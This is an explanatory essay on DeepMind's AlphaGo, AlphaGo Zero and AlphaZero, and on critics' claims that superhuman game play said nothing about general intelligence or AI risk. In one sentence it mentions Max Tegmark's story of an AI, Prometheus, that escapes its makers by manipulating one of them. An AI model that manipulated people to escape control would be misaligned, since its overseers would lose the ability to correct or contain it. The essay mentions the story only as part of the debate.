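# After AlphaGo: the argument that superhuman game play showed nothing about general intelligence

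## AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero: what was built and what it achieved

DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence company that Google acquired in 2014, built the computer program AlphaGo to play the board game Go. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Its successor AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned Go without any record of human play. A second successor, AlphaZero (2017), used nearly the same procedure to learn chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go.

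The results started an argument about what they meant. Many researchers and journalists said that such a program could play only its own game, could not explain its moves and depended on exact rules. Some added that the results gave no support to fears about more general AI. The strength of these objections depends partly on how the programs worked and how much of their skill came from their designers.

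### Go and the problem of scoring a position

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a 19 by 19 grid. Stones never move, but a player who surrounds a group of enemy stones captures and removes it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Nothing is hidden and chance plays no part, so in principle a computer could find the best move by trying every continuation to the end of the game.

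Chess and Go have too many possible sequences of moves for a program to search them all. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016), which introduced AlphaGo, gives the number as roughly b^d, where b is the number of legal moves in a position and d is the length of a game. In chess, b is about 35 and d about 80. In Go, b is about 250 and d about 150, and 250^150 has 360 digits.

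Go's size was only part of the difficulty, because chess is also far too large to search to the end and programs mastered it anyway. A chess program looks some moves ahead, then scores the position it has reached. The scoring starts from things every beginner learns, such as that a rook is worth about five pawns. Go has no such piece values, because all stones are alike and the worth of each depends on the stones around it. In *Is AlphaGo Really Such a Big Deal?*, the computer scientist Michael Nielsen explained to lay readers that strong players judge a position by intuition and talk of its having "good shape". Decades of work had not turned that intuition into a formula. *The Way to Go*, an article in the journal of the International Computer Games Association, put the best programs of the early 2000s at an intermediate amateur level and noted that nobody had yet produced a reasonably good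 scoring function for complex positions.

From 2006, Go programs partly avoided the problem by using a technique called Monte Carlo tree search. The program plays many quick, partly random games from a position and counts how often each side wins. Go programs improved to strong amateur level with this technique and stayed there. Before AlphaGo, forecasters expected it to take at least ten more years for a program to beat a professional on the full board.

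### Deep Blue: a score that people wrote

The best-known earlier victory of this kind came in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match. Deep Blue's builders, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), credited the win to several things, including a purpose-built chess chip, massive parallel computing, a database of grandmaster games and a complex evaluation function. People designed this function, which scored positions, and by Nielsen's account it combined more than 8,000 factors. One factor lowered the value of a rook stuck behind a pawn of its own colour, but by less if the pawn could move out of the way by capturing.

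Later chess programs followed this plan. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how Stockfish, a champion chess program of 2016, scored a position. Stockfish measured many hand-made features, such as material, pawn structure and king safety, multiplied each by a weight and added up the results. The programmers also supplied a book of openings, tables of solved endgames and many rules for deciding which lines of play to examine more deeply. Nearly all of this was specific to chess, so a team working on another game had to do most of the work again. The work never succeeded for Go. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on machine learning and games, no scientist found good enough rules of thumb.

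### How AlphaGo worked

DeepMind's engineers let the program learn to judge positions itself. They used neural networks, which are mathematical functions with very many adjustable values called weights. Training changes the weights in tiny steps, each slightly improving the network's output on some measure.

AlphaGo's *policy network* estimates which moves are promising. Silver and colleagues first trained it to imitate human players, using almost 30 million positions from 160,000 games played online by highly ranked players. On positions outside the training set, it picked the human player's move 57% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best result from any other research group.

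Because the aim was to win rather than to imitate human players, the network then played against earlier copies of itself, a method known as *self-play*. Training made the moves from won games more likely and those from lost games less likely. The improved network beat the purely imitative one in more than 80% of games. Without looking ahead, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations for every move.

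Self-play also produced the training data for the *value network*, which estimates who is likely to win from a given position, a judgement nobody had managed to write down. DeepMind first tried training it on the human games, but neighbouring positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, so the network memorised the results. When DeepMind instead generated some 30 million new games by self-play and trained the network on a single position from each, it did almost as well on new positions as on those in its training data.

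AlphaGo combined the two networks using *tree search*, which means looking ahead by trying moves and replies. The policy network narrowed the search to a few plausible moves at each turn, and the value network scored the positions where the search stopped. AlphaGo also played a fast, rough game from each of those positions to the end and averaged the outcome with the value network's score. The search returned more often to moves that were scoring well, and AlphaGo played the move it had visited most. To search this way, AlphaGo needed a program that could compute the exact position after any move, which the rules of Go make easy to write.

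In these experiments, the policy network trained to imitate human players guided the search better than the one trained by self-play, even though the self-play network was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues supposed this was because people consider a varied handful of good moves, while training to win concentrates on a single best one.

Running on one machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. It still relied on some human knowledge of Go. Besides the positions of the stones, its networks received facts that programmers had thought useful, such as whether a move would succeed in a "ladder", a zigzag chase that can run across the whole board. The fast, rough games also used small hand-made patterns. But in its first match with a professional, AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov, and no engineer had written its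 scoring function. One consequence, the neuroscientist Christof Koch explained in Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master*, was that Deep Blue's programmers could add an explicit rule for a particular position, whereas AlphaGo's knowledge was spread through the weights of its networks.

### The matches against people

AlphaGo played its first professional opponent, the European champion Fan Hui, on 5–9 October 2015 and won the formal match 5–0. No program had previously beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap. Fan Hui won two of five informal games played at a faster pace. DeepMind withheld the result until its paper appeared in *Nature* on 28 January 2016.

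AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles, in Seoul in March 2016. In the five months before the match, its networks had been made larger, and its value network had learned from games that the full program, including search, played against itself. AlphaGo won 4–1, losing the fourth game. In its account of the match, Google highlighted AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game, which, according to the program's own data, had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human.

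In January 2017 a stronger version, AlphaGo Master, played leading professionals online and won all 60 games. In May 2017 it played Ke Jie of China, the world number one, at Wuzhen and won all three games (Hong Kong Free Press, 2017). On the day of the final game, Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, and David Silver, who led the research, announced in *AlphaGo's next move* (2017) that AlphaGo would play no more matches.

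### AlphaGo Zero: no human games

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, published by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues in October 2017, described AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and trained without any human games. Its designers also removed the hand-made inputs, leaving only the positions of the stones and the recent history of the board. They combined the policy and value networks into one and stopped using fast, rough games to evaluate positions.

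DeepMind replaced the human games with the program's own search as the source of good examples. A search guided by the network usually finds better moves than the network picks alone. AlphaGo Zero played games against itself, running such a search at every move. Training then adjusted the network to predict the moves the search had preferred and the eventual winner. The improved network made the next round of searches stronger, and the cycle repeated.

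After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the exact version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. It ran on one machine with four of Google's specialised chips, while its opponent used 48. A second run, with a larger network, lasted 40 days and 29 million games and produced a player that beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master is a useful comparison because it had the same network design and learning algorithm but began from human games and kept the hand-made features.

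Silver and colleagues also trained a network of identical design on human games alone. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero surpassed it in playing strength within the first 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later came to prefer new variations. It was slow to learn ladders, which human beginners encounter very early.

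"Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge" lists the knowledge that AlphaGo Zero's designers still supplied: the rules, a way of scoring finished games, a network whose shape matched the grid of the board, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its value.

### AlphaZero: one procedure for three games

AlphaZero did not exploit board symmetry as AlphaGo Zero had. The rules of Go are the same from every side of the board, but in chess pawns move only forwards and castling differs between kingside and queenside. Chess and shogi can also end in a draw, so AlphaZero's network estimated the expected result rather than the chance of winning. DeepMind released a preprint in December 2017, and Silver, Hubert and colleagues published the full evaluation, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, in *Science* a year later.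 They used the same algorithm and network design for all three games, and the same settings except for the amount of random exploration and the schedule for the size of the training steps.

The opponents were Stockfish in chess, the champion program Elmo in shogi, and AlphaGo Zero in Go.

| Game | Training time (2018) | Preprint, 100 games | *Science*, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 9 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
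| Shogi | about 12 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses | won 91.2% of games |
| Go | about 13 days | 60 wins, 40 losses | won 61% of games |

Training was short but used a great deal of computing, with 5,000 of Google's chips generating the self-play games. The matches in the preprint allowed one minute per move. In later matches, each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and AlphaZero also beat a newer version of Stockfish and a variant with a strong opening book. In Go, AlphaZero played the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, not the stronger one trained for 40 days.

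Stockfish examined about 60 million positions a second, while AlphaZero examined about 60,000. AlphaZero had no opening book, endgame tables or list of chess features. In *AlphaZero*, an announcement for general readers, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) described replacing hand-made rules with a neural network and general-purpose algorithms.

### Trained programs, training methods and general intelligence

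The name "AlphaZero" can refer to a trained program or to a training method, and much of the later argument depends on the distinction. A *trained program* is one finished set of network weights together with its search, such as the AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol or the AlphaZero that beat Stockfish. A *training method* is the procedure that produces trained programs, and people can run it again on another game. Silver and colleagues ran one method three times, starting from random weights each time, and obtained three separate programs.

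None of the three can play another's game. The chess network takes in an 8 by 8 board and chooses among 4,672 encoded moves, while the Go network takes in a 19 by 19 board and chooses among 362. Each is a *narrow system*, meaning a trained program that performs only one task or a small family of tasks. Deep Blue was narrow too, but it had no comparable training method. For another game, IBM could mainly reuse its engineers' experience and a general approach to search.

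*General intelligence* means the ability to learn and perform a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones, at least as well as people do. DeepMind had a similar standard in mind in 2016. In its announcement after the Lee Sedol match, Google described AlphaGo's methods as general purpose but conceded that a machine able to learn the full range of human intellectual tasks was "still a long way" off.

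## What researchers and journalists said, and the argument their statements add up to

DeepMind announced AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui in January 2016. Soon afterwards, Hassabis accepted that some people might worry about AI's growing abilities, but added, "We're still talking about a game here," according to *Man vs machine*, Dunham's report for Reuters. Hassabis also acknowledged that AlphaGo needed millions of practice games to get good, while a human expert needs thousands. DeepMind's researchers still expected such programs to be useful outside games, for example in medical diagnosis and eventually in scientific research.

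Over the next two years, critics in universities, rival companies and the press made similar points at greater length but drew different conclusions. Some of the headlines were stronger than the arguments below them.

### January 2016: Marcus and Business Insider

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, wrote one of the early critical assessments. Afflictor's *The Go Journey Is Still Not Over* reprinted a passage with two complaints. The first was that newspapers had reported a win over a "Go champion", although Fan Hui was only the European champion and ranked 633rd in the world. The second was that many commentators had treated the win as a triumph of neural networks over older, logic-based AI, although AlphaGo combined its networks with tree search. AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol in March answered the first complaint. The second remained correct and also applies to AlphaGo Zero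 and AlphaZero.

Neither complaint concerns general intelligence. On that subject, Business Insider's *Google's Go win was a massive step forward for AI* quoted Marcus as saying that the real question was whether the technology could be "taken out of the game world and into the real world". The reporter introduced this with the much stronger claim that even a win over Lee Sedol would mean only that the program was extremely good at Go, and that "it says nothing about more general applications of its intelligence". Later work could answer Marcus's question either way, but the reporter answered it before the match, in terms that no result could have changed.

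Marcus cited the stakes, "possibly even the human race" among them, as a reason to be exact about what DeepMind had and had not done. He was not dismissing fears about AI. The reassurance in the article came from Martin Müller, an expert on game-playing programs at the University of Alberta. The reporter paraphrased him as saying that a "Terminator-like" AI was probably a safe way off. Müller said of AlphaGo, "it's not Skynet - it's a Go program". Skynet is the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.

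### March 2016: reactions to the Lee Sedol match

On 14 March 2016, before the last game in Seoul, Langford, a machine learning researcher at Microsoft, complained of "giddy overstatement" in the press in *Alphago Is Not the Solution to AI*. Langford's examples were *Wired*'s announcement that machines had conquered the last games and a claim, carried by the technology site Slashdot, that true AI needed no more big breakthroughs.

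Langford gave two technical reasons for doubt. Monte Carlo tree search worked unusually well in Go, so AlphaGo's approach might not extend to board games where the technique worked less well. On whether it would, he wrote, "Maybe? It will be interesting to see," and within two years AlphaZero showed that it did for chess and shogi. His other reason concerned exploration. DeepMind's earlier learning system for Atari video games had done poorly on about a quarter of them. Langford suspected that it explored only locally, by departing at random from what it already did, and so missed rewards at the end of a long sequence of actions. Researchers knew of far more efficient ways to explore, but these relied on tables rather than the function fitting that neural networks do. AlphaZero's success at board games did little to solve that problem.

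Langford thought that people working on these techniques generally understood all this, but that it was getting lost in news reports. He feared an "overpromise/bust cycle" that would harm the field. He did not discuss in his post whether AI is dangerous.

Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, recommended Langford's post and called the Slashdot claim "completely, utterly, ridiculously wrong". Information Age's *DeepMind’s AlphaGo victory not true AI, says Facebook’s AI chief* quoted his explanation, which compared intelligence to a cake. In his comparison, the cake itself is unsupervised learning, which means finding patterns in unlabelled data. The icing is supervised learning, from examples with the right answers attached, and the cherry is reinforcement learning, from rewards. AlphaGo had used supervised learning on human moves, then reinforcement learning from wins and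 losses. LeCun said researchers did not know how to make the cake, and that there might be other obstacles they did not yet know about.

As the article pointed out, LeCun ran a competing laboratory whose own Go program had not yet beaten a professional, but his argument does not depend on that. It concerns training methods rather than the trained program. He said that true AI would require a kind of learning that researchers had not mastered; he did not object that AlphaGo could play only Go. The article's opening line says he dismissed the victory as "not true artificial intelligence", but that phrase does not appear in the remarks it quotes. He later kept the cake analogy but changed what the cake represented. By the time of Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019), it was self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting parts of its data from other parts.

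Jean-Christophe Baillie, the founder of Novaquark, thought that AlphaGo lacked more than a particular kind of learning. In IEEE Spectrum's *Why AlphaGo Is Not AI* (2016), he conceded that what counts as AI is partly a matter of definition. He asked instead whether systems like AlphaGo would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and answered "Not quite". He argued that a general intelligence would have to work out for itself what things mean, whereas in existing programs "all the meaning is actually provided by the designer". He wrote that such a program does not understand what is going on and has a narrow domain of expertise.

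Baillie divided the problem into four, according to a summary of his essay, Synced's *Why AlphaGo is not AI*:

- An agent has to structure the information it receives. Deep learning had made great progress here.
- It has to connect that information to the world. The philosophical name for this is the symbol grounding problem, and the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad illustrated it in 1990 with a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every symbol leads only to more symbols. Baillie thought that the solution required a body, and concluded that "there is no AI without robotics".
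- It has to share its meanings with other agents, through language and culture.
- It needs some motive to act at all, such as curiosity.

If Baillie was right, no amount of success at Go would add up to general intelligence, but deep learning could still be part of what is needed. In his own list, he credits it with progress on the first problem, and he drew no conclusion about danger.

Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, wrote in *Why a Machine Defeating a Human Does Not Signal the Apocalypse* (2016) that machines "will likely replace us in any well-defined task". The article is less comforting than its headline, which Scientific American supplied and which contains the only use of the word "apocalypse". He argued that a machine improves by leaving out whatever its task does not require, while people are good at too many things to be the best at any one. A hoe, for example,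 digs up roots better than a handaxe but cuts wood worse. Littman applied the same reasoning to mental work, and noted that the best chess program would already beat the best person about 76% of the time.

Littman then asked how people could remain valuable if specialised machines would eventually do everything better. He answered that human intelligence keeps extending and redefining itself, so the measures of success change. This is an argument about human worth, and he did not discuss whether a more general system would be safe. His point about specialisation suggests that superhuman game programs should appear whether or not general AI is close, though he did not say so. AlphaZero fits this only partly, because its chess program was as specialised as Stockfish but was produced by a much less specialised method.

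Quartz, an online business publication, did draw conclusions about the danger of AI from the game in March 2016. Its journalist admired AlphaGo's designers for building a system that came up with its own decision rules, and thought this promising for other large problems where writing the rules by hand was unworkable. But the journalist contrasted Go, which has no chance or hidden information, with understanding a joke or guessing when someone is lying, and concluded that AlphaGo was unlikely to "seduce or kill anyone anytime soon" and that its win did not mean AI was "poised to displace humanity itself". The conclusion about AlphaGo is plainly true, but the properties of Go support the conclusion about AI in general much less directly.

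In a statement about the match, published by Google, DeepMind accepted that AlphaGo was far from general intelligence. It still described the win as a small but significant step towards making machines smart, and said the test "bodes well for AI's potential in solving other problems".

Some researchers concerned about the long-term risks of AI also thought the result was informative. Conn (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Fears*, interviewed two of them for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology. The computer scientist Stuart Russell saw nothing radically new in AlphaGo's design. Researchers had considered tree search for chess as early as 1913, and neural networks dated from the 1940s. Many had assumed that Go would require something more, perhaps a way of breaking the board into parts and analysing each, as human players do. Russell had hoped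 for such a method, because a machine would probably need it to deal with the real world. AlphaGo won without it, so he concluded that "the techniques may be more powerful than we thought".

Victoria Krakovna, a machine learning researcher and a co-founder of the institute, thought general AI might require fewer further breakthroughs than people had believed. This is compatible with LeCun's view that at least one large breakthrough was still missing. Their emphasis differed because LeCun was correcting people who thought the work was done, while Krakovna was revising an estimate of how much was left. Conn also reported that AI researchers did not expect AlphaGo to lead soon to the destruction of humanity, a point on which critics and worriers agreed.

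That same month, Nielsen expected the advance to have far-reaching consequences, while The Conversation's *Google’s Go victory shows AI thinking can be unpredictable* presented the program's unpredictability as a cause for concern.

### 2017 and 2018: reactions to AlphaGo Zero

After AlphaGo Zero, critics could no longer object that the program had learned from people, and they put more weight on the kind of problem it had solved. In October 2017, the World Economic Forum's *This Google AI just thrashed its former self at Go* pointed out that Go is a tightly constrained problem and that the training required accurate simulation of millions of games. Hassabis again added a caveat, saying in remarks quoted in Synergia Foundation's *AlphaGo wins again* that he thought the system was good enough to make progress on real problems, "even though we're obviously a long way from full AI".

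Subbarao Kambhampati, a professor at Arizona State University, gave the fullest version of the critical case in an ASU Now interview, *AI taught itself to beat us at our own game*, about two weeks after DeepMind's announcement. He was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society. He called AlphaGo Zero an impressive technical achievement but "still an example of narrow AI". He said chess and Go have little in common with the real world, even though people regard skill at them as a sign of high intellect. AlphaGo Zero depended on "unlimited self-play with a perfect simulator", which few real tasks allow. People have to learn from far fewer examples, he said, and they do so by drawing on background knowledge built up over a lifetime.

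The interviewer next asked what people had to gain from creating intelligence greater than their own. Kambhampati compared narrow AI with calculators and cranes, which outdo people at one thing and so extend what people can do. The interviewer then asked about the dangers of AI to the economy and to mankind. Kambhampati found the arguments of the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had both warned that AI could threaten humanity, "rather far-fetched". He said such scenarios often distracted from the effects of automation on society, then discussed routine jobs and retraining.

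Kambhampati did not say that his third answer follows from his first, although a reader could easily infer that Musk and Bostrom are wrong because AlphaGo Zero is narrow and needs a perfect simulator. He did not mention AlphaGo Zero when he discussed the threat, and he did not say that its success was no evidence about general intelligence. He gave almost no reason for "far-fetched", since his remark about distraction concerns what people should discuss, not whether the arguments are sound.

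LeCun similarly kept the two subjects apart. *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away* (Castellanos, April 2017) reported that he thought human-level AI was decades away and a Hollywood-style robot takeover even less likely. His reported remarks were about the state of the whole field rather than AlphaGo.

The journalist Brian Bergstein connected the subjects more openly in late 2017. His MIT Technology Review essay, *The Great AI Paradox*, discusses two ideas, that automation threatens jobs and that superintelligent machines threaten humanity. Bergstein took the first seriously and called the second "a diversion", citing what existing systems lacked. The computer that wins at Go, he wrote, "has no idea it's playing Go as opposed to golf", and it does not know what would happen if someone pushed the board more than halfway off a table. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made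 a similar objection, distinguishing doing a task well from having the understanding we would expect of a person who did it.

Bergstein thought common sense was a separate problem from the ones machine learning had been solving, and that nobody had a clear path to it. He raised this against a story by the physicist Max Tegmark, in which an AI called Prometheus escapes its makers by manipulating one of them. Bergstein objected that Prometheus had "somehow made the leap" to common sense and a grasp of social nuance. He did use the limits of existing machines to cast doubt on a future danger, but the Go program was only one of his examples, along with voice assistants and self-driving cars. He also granted that the chance of computers displacing people was greater than zero.

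In March 2018, Andrey Kurenkov, a graduate student who edited the website Skynet Today, published *AlphaGo Zero Is Not A Sign of Imminent Human-Level AI* (Kurenkov, 2018), the most thorough critique of AlphaGo Zero itself. He argued that Go is hard only within the easiest class of AI problems. It has no chance or hidden information, the board doesn't change while a player thinks, and a computer can simulate and score games with little computation. He considered the number of possible moves the only difficulty. Kurenkov also noted that the program had to learn each game separately, and thought the technique could handle little beyond two-player games on a grid. He concluded that people could safely dismiss predictions of imminent AGI "based only on AlphaGo's success".

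Kurenkov's essay contains two claims that are hard to reconcile. He wrote that AlphaGo Zero, like Deep Blue, was an expensive system built purely to play a game, and that it represented "little if any progress" on the truly hard problems of AI. But he also asked whether its techniques could reach far beyond Go and answered "Probably, yes", because deep learning and self-play are more general than Deep Blue's hand-written rules.

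In March, Kurenkov described the video game Dota 2, in which two teams fight in real time with limited information, as far beyond the reach of current methods. Later in 2018, in The Gradient's *Reinforcement learning's foundational flaw*, he reported that OpenAI's programs had beaten a team of human players after training purely by self-play, without any major advance in algorithms. He added that Dota was still easy to simulate and that the training had taken thousands of years' worth of play. His point about simulation is fair, but he had misjudged how far existing methods would go.

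The essay in The Gradient also criticized current AI as "opaque" and said a network that learned from scratch, as AlphaGo Zero did, was about the least explainable kind. Neither essay argued that AI was harmless. Kurenkov said he was writing against unwarranted hype.

Hassabis made much the same point about simulation in December 2018. In an interview quoted in Slashdot's *Artificial General Intelligence is Nowhere Close To Being a Reality*, he called board games "quite easy in some ways" because it is clear how one state leads to the next, and said the real world was much trickier.

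### The argument in six steps

No one in this record stated a complete argument from AlphaGo's limits to the conclusion that fears of general AI had gained nothing from its success. Put together, though, the statements suggest one:

1. The trained program plays only Go.
2. It cannot explain its moves.
3. It needs a perfect simulator, meaning a program that returns the exact result of any action, at no real-world cost, as often as asked.
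4. So it is not generally intelligent.
5. So its success is no evidence about general intelligence, including whether people can build it and how soon.
6. So fears of general AI gain no support from its success.

Step 4 follows from step 1 alone, since a system that can do only one thing does not perform a wide range of tasks. Step 2 adds little support, because strong human players cannot fully explain their judgements either, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. Step 3 is mainly about the training method and matters more to step 5, because a method that works only where exact simulation is available may never work for most real tasks. Researchers interviewed by Quanta Magazine (2018) also discussed this difference between games and real problems.

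Step 5 moves from what the program could do to what its success indicated about other systems, including ones nobody had built. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about that kind of inference. Step 6 introduces general AI risk, the claim that AI systems with broad abilities could cause catastrophic harm, especially by pursuing goals people did not intend. As worded here, step 6 is only the claim that AlphaGo did not add to the case for worrying, which would leave any earlier case as strong as before. Someone who accepted all six steps would still need a further argument to conclude that general AI is not a danger.

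In the table below, "separately" means the speaker held a view of this kind but did not base it on AlphaGo. A dash means the speaker did not assert the step in the statements described above.

| Speaker | 1. Only Go | 2. No explanation | 3. Simulator | 4. Not general | 5. No evidence | 6. Fears gain no support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, 2016–2018 | partly | – | partly | yes | rejected | partly |
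| Marcus, January 2016 | – | – | – | partly | left open | – |
| Reporter for Business Insider, January 2016 | yes | – | partly | yes | yes | partly |
| Langford, March 2016 | partly | – | – | yes | – | – |
| LeCun, 2016–2017 | – | – | – | yes | – | separately |
| Baillie, 2016 | yes | – | – | yes | – | – |
| Littman, March 2016 | yes | – | – | yes | – | headline only |
| Journalist for Quartz, March 2016 | partly | – | partly | yes | – | yes |
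| Kambhampati, November 2017 | yes | – | yes | yes | – | separately |
| Bergstein, late 2017 | – | – | – | yes | partly | yes |
| Kurenkov, 2018 | yes | yes | yes | yes | partly | – |

The pattern among these eleven speakers is suggestive, though they are not a representative sample. Nearly all of them asserted step 4, including the head of the company that built the program. Only a reporter asserted step 5 outright. Kurenkov supplied all three premises but wrote nothing about danger. Bergstein came closest to arguing for step 6, but relied on the program's lack of understanding rather than on those premises.

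### Warnings against hype and dismissals of risk

Langford, LeCun and Kurenkov were warning against hype, specifically the claim that general AI was imminent or needed no further breakthroughs. To answer that claim, they only had to show that something important was missing, and they did this well. Their warnings are also consistent with taking the risk seriously, as Marcus did when he cited what might be at stake for humanity as a reason to be accurate.

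To dismiss the risk, a critic has to argue that nobody will build general AI, that it will come too late to matter now, or that people will be able to control it. A list of what AlphaGo lacked supports at most the second claim. Someone could agree with LeCun that human-level AI was decades away and still think it would be dangerous when it came.

The critics who dismissed the risk were partly responding to public alarm. Conn cited a British Science Association survey, released in the week the Seoul match ended, in which 36% of the public feared that AI would destroy humanity and 60% feared that it would take over jobs. Kambhampati and Bergstein both thought the first fear distracted from the second. Madeleine Clare Elish, a Columbia University anthropologist whom Conn interviewed, made a similar point about bias, security and privacy. This complaint is about priorities, so it could be right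 even if the long-term danger were real. Oren Etzioni, who also criticised alarm about AI, compared AlphaGo unfavourably with a ten-year-old in Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*.

Bergstein defended his priorities with a comparison to asteroids. One could destroy civilisation, he wrote, and it is good that NASA keeps watch, but since we know of none on course to hit us, "we have more pressing problems to deal with". The comparison is weaker than it looks because astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path years ahead. AI researchers had no comparable way to predict progress in their field, as their forecasts for Go had shown.

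## "It can play only Go": the trained program, the training method and the field

The sentence "AlphaGo can play only Go" can be about the trained program, the training method or the field. It is true of the trained program that beat Lee Sedol. Applied to the training method, it means that DeepMind's procedure works only for Go, which AlphaZero had made partly false by December 2017. People also used the sentence as a forecast that researchers who could build AlphaGo were still nowhere near building something broader, which only later systems could test.

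Writers still claim that trained game programs cannot generalize, sometimes while conceding that the methods behind them can be used elsewhere. *LLM Chess* (2025), which tests language models at chess, grants that some architectures and algorithms from computer chess have succeeded in other areas, but calls chess engines "unable to generalize". These statements are consistent because the criticism applies to the trained programs, not the methods.

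### The trained program could not play even other kinds of Go

AlphaGo was narrower than the word "Go" suggests. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), the cognitive scientists Lake, Ullman and colleagues pointed out that people play many versions of the game. Boards range from 9 by 9 to 38 by 38, and some are triangles, hexagons or a map of the English city of Milton Keynes. A board can have holes in it, or form a torus, on which each edge joins the opposite edge. Other versions change the aim. In First Capture Go, the first player to capture a stone wins, while in NoGo, players try to avoid capturing anything. Time Is Money Go adds the seconds left on each player's clock to the score, and some versions have four or more players.

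A skilled player can adapt to variants of Go without relearning the game. Lake and colleagues attribute this to the way people think of Go as a game with an opponent, a goal and rules, and of their strategies as responses to those. When a rule changes, they can work out which strategies must change too. AlphaGo had no comparable way to adapt. Its rules were in the program that computed positions, and its networks contained only the judgements produced by training under those rules. If a programmer had joined the edges of the board to make a torus, the networks would still have assigned value to corners that no longer existed. Search under the new rules would have corrected some of these mistakes, but the networks also directed the search.

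Lake and colleagues thought many of the variants would require substantial reprogramming and retraining, directed by AlphaGo's programmers rather than by AlphaGo itself. They took this as a sign that AlphaGo did not understand Go as people do, which goes beyond the claim that it could not play the variants.

In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, Gary Marcus (2018) proposed some simpler tests. A person looking at a Go position can say whether it is symmetrical, whether it has more black stones than white, and where to play to lose territory on purpose. Marcus observed that AlphaZero could do none of this. Counting stones is trivial for a computer, but someone has to write the code, whereas a person needs only to hear the question. For any position, AlphaZero's network produces only a set of move probabilities and an expected result. A programmer could get a rough answer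 to the question about losing territory by picking the moves the network scored worst, but the programmer would have to come up with that method.

### How many games it took

Lake and colleagues also compared how many games AlphaGo and Lee Sedol had practiced on before their match in Seoul. DeepMind had repeated AlphaGo's self-play training several times, using stronger versions each time, so the program effectively learned from 100 million games or more. Lee had probably played around 50,000 in his life, so AlphaGo's total was about 2,000 times larger. They found it impressive that Lee could compete at all, and asked what it would take to build a professional-level program that learned from only 50,000 games.

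The number of training games matters to the argument about narrowness because AlphaGo's skill at Go did not help it learn anything else. If every new task needs millions of games of its own, the method is practical only where games are very easy to generate.

One objection is that the comparison is unfair, because Lee came to Go with years of other experience while a network starts from random weights. Lake and colleagues agreed that people start with far more, and said this was their point. People learn a new game quickly because they already know about objects, other people's intentions and often other games. The comparison therefore shows how much a learner gains from what it already knows, not that AlphaGo's learning algorithm is 2,000 times worse than the brain's. In self-play, AlphaGo could draw only on what it had learned about Go.

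The number of games has since fallen. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its three-day run and became far stronger than the version that beat Lee. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) described KataGo, an open-source program whose network reached what Wu roughly labelled strong professional level after about a million games of self-play. That is 20 times Lee's lifetime total, down from 2,000 times.

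KataGo learns faster than AlphaZero partly because it gets more information from each game. AlphaZero's value estimate is trained only on who won. KataGo's network also predicts the final score and which player will own each point of the board. If it loses because it misjudged one corner, the ownership prediction is wrong in that corner, so training can correct the judgement that caused the loss. Many of Wu's improvements could carry over to other games, but some are specific to Go. KataGo's inputs include facts about the game that AlphaZero did without, such as which stones an opponent can capture in a ladder, and Wu found that these still sped up learning considerably.

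### What DeepMind built in for each game

Marcus was mainly objecting to DeepMind's claim that AlphaGo Zero had started *tabula rasa*, as a blank slate. He set out the issue as a formula:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here *a* stands for built-in algorithms, *r* for built-in ways of representing information, *k* for built-in knowledge and *e* for experience. In a true blank slate, *r* and *k* would be zero and *a* would be tiny, perhaps just a rule for adjusting weights after a reward. Everything else would come from experience.

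AlphaGo Zero's programmers supplied the rules, the structure of the board, its symmetries and the tree search. They also chose convolutional layers for the network, which let it recognise a pattern of stones anywhere on the board. DeepMind's earlier Atari system had none of the search, rules or symmetries and learned from pixels, the score and the joystick moves. Marcus suspected that the Atari system would fail at Go, though he had no test to cite. He concluded that AlphaGo showed "the power of building in the right stuff".

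Marcus was right that the programs did not start from a blank slate. But whether the method was limited to Go depends on which of the built-in parts were specific to Go. DeepMind used the same tree search and learning procedure for all three of AlphaZero's games. Marcus gave the symmetries as an example of human knowledge added for a particular game, since they help in Go but would do harm in chess. But AlphaZero did not use them even in Go, and it still beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero. From one game to the next, DeepMind had to change only the rules, the encoding of the board and moves, and two training settings. A later DeepMind program, MuZero, reduced the dependence on supplied rules.

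In March 2016, when AlphaGo still relied on human games and hand-made inputs, Langford was right to leave open whether the method would work beyond Go. Kambhampati spoke a month before the AlphaZero preprint. From December 2017, the claim that the method could master only Go was wrong.

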